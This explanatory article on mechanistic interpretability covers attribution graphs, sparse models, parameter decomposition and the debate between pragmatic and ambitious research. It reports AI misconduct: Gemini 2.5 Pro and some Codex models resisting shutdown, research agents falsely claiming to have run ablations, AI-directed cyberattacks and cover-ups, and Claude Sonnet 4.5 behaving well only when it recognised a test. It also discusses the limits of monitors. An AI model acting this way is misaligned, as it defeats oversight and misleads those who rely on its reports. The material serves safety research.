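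### One graph for each token

Each attribution graph explains a single token on a single prompt, and even after pruning it can have tens of thousands of edges. When Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025, it estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

A reasoning model can easily write 5,000 tokens before it answers. Reading the graph for every token, at three hours each, would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. An agent that uses tools for an hour can produce far more text. Many tokens are easy to predict and need no explanation, but researchers first have to find the ones that matter, for example by reading the whole output with a lens.

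A single description that covered all prompts, such as a wiring diagram of the direct weights between transcoder features, would let researchers avoid making a new graph for each prompt. However, this diagram mixes the connections the model uses with a huge number of accidental ones, called interference weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, look for ways to separate interference weights from the rest. They trained a one-layer transformer, split its computation into weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, and rated each weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. If researchers could identify the interference reliably, they could delete it and read what remains as a description of the model on every prompt. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss did predict whether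 it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to have. But a one-layer model has no chains of MLP layers, so studying one can't show how well this works for the deeper layers of a large model.

Tigges and colleagues summarise across prompts in another way, by finding "modes" for each neuron. The modes give a short list of the neuron's roles but don't explain how thousands of neurons work together during a long answer.

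Researchers can also explain only what changed when a reasoning model was trained from an earlier model, leaving out what it inherited. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains features to represent only how the MLP computation changed between the two. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, about 8,000 features per layer were enough in practice, compared with 32,000 for an earlier method. Training took an estimated 4.8 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth as many as the first Gemma Scope. These features could show what reasoning training added, but any answer that also depends on older abilities would remain partly unexplained.

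### Experts, long prompts and concepts without names

Many current models use a mixture of experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the router selects 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for every token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer. An attribution graph could hold the router's choice fixed, as it does with attention patterns, but then it would not explain the choice. The graph may also predict the effects of an intervention poorly, because a small change in the vector can activate a previously inactive expert.

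Adding experts doesn't necessarily mean that more neurons matter at once. Szatkowski and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models tolerate the removal of neurons inside their experts at least as well as dense models tolerate the removal of neurons. But inneratom-ai's clustering test suggests that some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router, so describing only the neurons could leave out an important part of the computation.

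Long prompts increase the amount of computation to explain even when the output is a single token. At the average of 235 active features per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 23,500 active features, and one of 100,000 tokens has 23.5 million. Attention grows faster still, because each head can compare every token with itself and all earlier ones:

n(n + 1)/2 = 5,050 pairs for 100 tokens, and about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens

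Researchers retrained GPT-2 for sparser attention, and the new version needed about one-sixteenth as many pairs to account for most of an attribution. That reduction helps, but it is far smaller than the millionfold growth in possible pairs in this example. To explain long-context behaviour, researchers will probably have to start by finding the few passages that matter, and they may miss cases where many passages each contribute a little.

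A model may also represent things for which people have no word. Researchers can usually see when such a feature is active and what it affects, but they may still be unable to describe it briefly. In Gemma Scope 2, frequently active features were slightly harder for a language model to describe than rare ones. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries to avoid very common features, and could eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionary easier to read, but if the model uses properties that apply to a large share of tokens, the dictionary has to split them up or leave them in its error.

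Tigges and colleagues describe units by their connections, which reduces the need for an existing word for what each unit represents. In Cammarata's preliminary audits, only 2–4% of neuron poles remained unexplained, but he didn't report how many of these represent something unfamiliar and how many are mixtures.

### What AI agents can do

If reading a graph takes hours, AI systems will have to do much of the reading. They already make many small judgements. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude for one test of how interpretable transcoder features and neurons are.

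The accuracy of explanations depends heavily on the task. Neuron descriptions written by Goodfire's agents gave 95% accuracy on the easy comparison with random text, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only modestly better than guessing at picking which of several similar features affects an answer.

For both tasks, researchers can find the answer by running the model. A complete investigation is harder to check, because an agent has to form a hypothesis, choose experiments, write code and interpret the results. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies although their code showed otherwise, which a reader could not have noticed from the written report alone.

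The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new cases. But it is also an AI agent and can make the same kind of mistake as the agents it checks. The speaker argues that automated research won't advance the field unless researchers automate at least some of the evaluation, and that researchers don't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators. Agents can propose many more explanations, but without reliable checks it is unclear how much of this is progress.

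### Training models whose weights are mostly zero

Researchers can train models that are easier to explain instead of building better tools for ordinary models. An MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B reads from and writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

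The researchers compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. These circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because removing only them severely reduced performance. Sparser weights also led to fewer active coordinates in the residual stream, although the training did not directly require this.

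OpenAI estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits easy to read beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many weights.

Later work has made more use of these models without making them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights. The tests covered one of OpenAI's sparse models for computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia 70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. Sparse models are attractive in large part because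 weights that are zero need no explanation.

A sparse model doesn't explain the dense model that people use, which may solve the same task differently. OpenAI therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. A bridge is a linear map that converts one model's activations at a given layer into the other's. The training aims to keep text prediction accurate when some layers come from the sparse model and the rest from the dense one. If this works, researchers can find a concept in the sparse model, change it, and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. But good predictions from a mixture of layers don't prove that both models compute them in the same way, just as a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation.

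### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and divides its weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

where each u and v is a vector and Δ is whatever the other terms leave over. For an input x, the first term calculates the dot product v₁·x and writes that multiple of u₁. A part therefore has one direction it reads and one it writes. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

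A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which only a few parts matter on any one input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested this by removing random combinations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method was more practical than its predecessor, but they applied it only to models slightly larger than the earlier method could handle.

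Removing parts at random can miss those whose effects cancel out. Suppose part A adds 5 to a score and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both may look unnecessary, but removing only A lowers the score by 5. With thousands of parts, a random sample may rarely include the most damaging combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore search for the removals that damage the output most and train the decomposition to withstand them. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

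Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The parts VPD found were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less often into several narrower ones. VPD also works on attention layers, where many of the parts span several heads. One pair of parts, for example, helps the model detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their findings to manually change how the model predicts emotions.

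*Interpreting language model parameters*, which announced this work, reports that the adversarial test seemed important for finding the parts that really mattered on a prompt. It suggests that this casts some doubt on circuits found with weaker tests. A part that withstands every combination of removals should also be easier to use in a description that covers many prompts, since its role doesn't depend on which unused parts are present.

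VPD has so far been hard to extend to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one matrix in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time for VPD, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for their own method.

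Cao and colleagues' method learns features of the residual stream and parts of the weight matrix together, so that each part is active exactly when its feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, while VPD relies partly on the output of the whole model, which may be dozens of layers away. This made it practical to apply the method to Qwen3 8B. But they left out VPD's requirement that the parts withstand removal, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their method therefore works at a larger scale but lacks the main reason to believe that VPD's parts match the computation.

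They also decomposed only one of about 250 matrices in Qwen3 8B, the attention output matrix of layer 17. In GPT-2 small, they connected parts across layers and recovered known steps of the indirect-object circuit, including induction and S-inhibition. The four-layer model is still the largest that anyone in this line of work has decomposed completely.

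## Should researchers still aim for a complete explanation?

Many researchers entered the field hoping to understand every part of a network. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Two of the largest teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have since moved much of their effort to narrower problems. Some researchers at OpenAI, Goodfire and the Alignment Research Center still think a full explanation is worth pursuing.

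### Why Google DeepMind changed course

According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Neel Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. His team at Google DeepMind gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would make any activation readable, and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error was good for or how low it had to be. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as the comparisons in which SAEs failed to beat ordinary probes.

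The team now picks a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, meaning a task on today's models that gives a clear result and tracks the larger goal. In one such task, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal had to find it. This proxy is imperfect. The colleagues' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

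The Google DeepMind team also thinks full explanation is hard because networks have both some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Nearly all the progress so far has been on the legible part. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the unexplained remainder is not just noise.

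### The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is work by Anthropic. Nanda also put it first in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The misbehaviour rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

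Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then reduced this awareness by subtracting a direction that represents being tested. With this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

For this, the researchers needed access to the model's activations, a direction that tracked test awareness, and a way to check that changing it affected behaviour. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, which neurons and attention heads take part, or how the awareness leads to a more ethical choice. SAEs did no better than the simple steering vector. Nanda and colleagues admit they would have predicted otherwise, because SAEs were supposed to find cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one. The researchers could have tried to make the tests more realistic instead, but the model could recognise text written by language models, which ruled out most of the easy ways to do that.

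The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the test situations were contrived and the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also raises the possibility that the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vector in situations that the model already takes to be real. If it misbehaved more there too, reduced test awareness could not be the whole reason. An explanation of how test awareness changes the model's choices would settle the question more directly, so more detailed interpretability would still be useful even after this success.

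Test awareness is still a problem a year later. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it along with whether test results carry over to real use.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they produce behaviour together. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research, including work that describes how models think at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

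One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could make up for some of this loss.

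Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation drove the decision. They need an answer soon after the incident, and a partial one is often enough to act on.

Some investigations don't require examining a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming,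 occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. Nanda and colleagues could not investigate those models because their weights are not public. Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest of the pragmatists' methods, but it will solve fewer of these cases if models write down less of their reasoning.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of a complete explanation, which he presents as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the results can mislead. A proper debugger shows much more at once and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expects seeing inside the model to matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour,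 for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

His other argument is that future systems will probably differ a lot from today's models, and researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it. If they know only that it has worked so far, it may stop working without warning.

Gao also thinks the field has made more progress than the pragmatists suggest. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The newer test is also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just over prompts for the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison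 is imperfect, since OpenAI trained new models to be interpretable rather than explaining existing ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and predicts a long path from there to the company's most powerful models.

Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic about ordinary models. Cammarata, who had long been pessimistic, argues that readable neurons let researchers study a network directly and run experiments with large numbers of AI agents, without first building a dictionary. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and says his retrained image classifier is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He calls all this a working hypothesis. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also expects that researchers can make frontier AI understandable,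 but is less sure they will do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

The Alignment Research Center sets a stricter standard for explanations. It looks for formal explanations that a computer can check, so that their value doesn't depend on whether a person finds them convincing. Such an explanation could help estimate the risk of rare behaviours. For example, a model might do something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in 10,000. If the explanation contains no link between the conditions, a reasonable first estimate is that they coincide on one input in 100 million, which is too rare for ordinary testing to find. If it shows that one condition tends to cause the other, the estimate could rise to as much as one in 10,000. But if the conditions are linked and the explanation omits the link, the first estimate would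 be far too low.

Researchers can want a full explanation without believing that one is near. For example, Jacob Hilton, who works at the Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of what the best models do is understood.

### Does pragmatism crowd out discovery?

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that researchers can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had only pursued plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. The Google DeepMind team concedes that this may be right and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research, but it thinks more researchers do such work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

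Little data exists on how researchers divide their time. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks, but we can't judge from this whether the number is too high. Nanda and colleagues say they find it hard to judge whether the area is overcrowded.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by a little-known critic, objects that pragmatists judge methods that use a model's internals by the same results as prompting, even though those methods take more effort. It argues that the methods that survive are then the ones that score best on the chosen measure, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This risk is real, although the hidden-goal task shows that a measure can also reward understanding. Skipping such comparisons is risky too, since researchers spent a long time improving SAE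 reconstruction scores before learning how little this helped with other tasks.

### Can partial tools rule out a hidden mechanism?

Partial tools can reveal a dangerous mechanism but cannot show that a model has none. Sonnet 4.5 counted characters to decide where to break a line, yet J-lens readouts showed no sign of the numbers. A monitor that read only the J-space would miss a dangerous computation of the same kind.

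Behavioural tests have a similar limit. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. In a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 cases. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which fails when a model can tell the two apart.

A nearly complete explanation could fail in the same way. Suppose a hidden mechanism acts on one token in a million, and leaving it out of the explanation raises the prediction loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, so the explanation would look almost perfect by the usual scores. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues more generally that to answer a question about a model with certainty, researchers would have to show that no structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter once had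 more hope for arguments that fall short of proof, but thinks self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make those difficult in practice too.

A description that covers 99% of a network gives no guarantee about the rest, which weakens the strongest argument for aiming for a complete explanation. To get a guarantee, researchers would need to explain the whole network or find a limit on what the unexplained parts can do. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for the most damaging removals, is a step towards such a limit, but so far only for a very small model.

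The Google DeepMind team responds by choosing goals that don't require proving a negative. For example, it may be enough to have strong evidence that a model deliberately sabotaged one piece of code, without showing that it is safe everywhere else. Combining several imperfect checks can also reduce the risk. If three independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases, together they miss 0.8%. But if all three depend on the model putting its plans into words, they may all miss the same 20%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

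### What would count as failure?

Gao argues that ambitious researchers can measure their progress even without an exact definition of full understanding. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures they can think of, so they have to use weaker measures and tighten them as methods improve. He also proposes, as a milestone, building an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 12-layer language model from 2018. Studying it could show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. At present, neurons and connections picked at random from a weight-sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits OpenAI has isolated.

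These milestones can show success more easily than failure. If nobody produces an interpretable GPT-1 in the next few years, the goal may be impossible, or the tools may not be ready. In a comment on Gao's post, one supporter of ambitious work said they would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. By that standard, disappointing results today are only weak evidence against an approach.

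A better test would fix the model, the measure and the budget in advance. OpenAI's estimate of how much more compute a weight-sparse model needs than an ordinary one is a starting point. If that factor grew as researchers moved from GPT-1 to GPT-2, it would be evidence against the weight-sparse approach, though not against every route to full understanding.

Proxy tasks can show sooner that a method fails, but they can also make a method look successful when it isn't. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

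### Where the camps agree

The two camps disagree mainly about how much effort each kind of work deserves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team describes reverse-engineering as one bet among many and says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably worked on an important task. Gao says that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but he thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt. Both camps want explanations to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong, and the DeepMind team accepts such a prediction as a proxy task.

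The difference shrinks further if ambitious researchers settle for explanations that are more robust than today's but still incomplete. The commenter who doubted that anyone could rule out hidden structure asks why people should still call such work ambitious rather than pragmatic.
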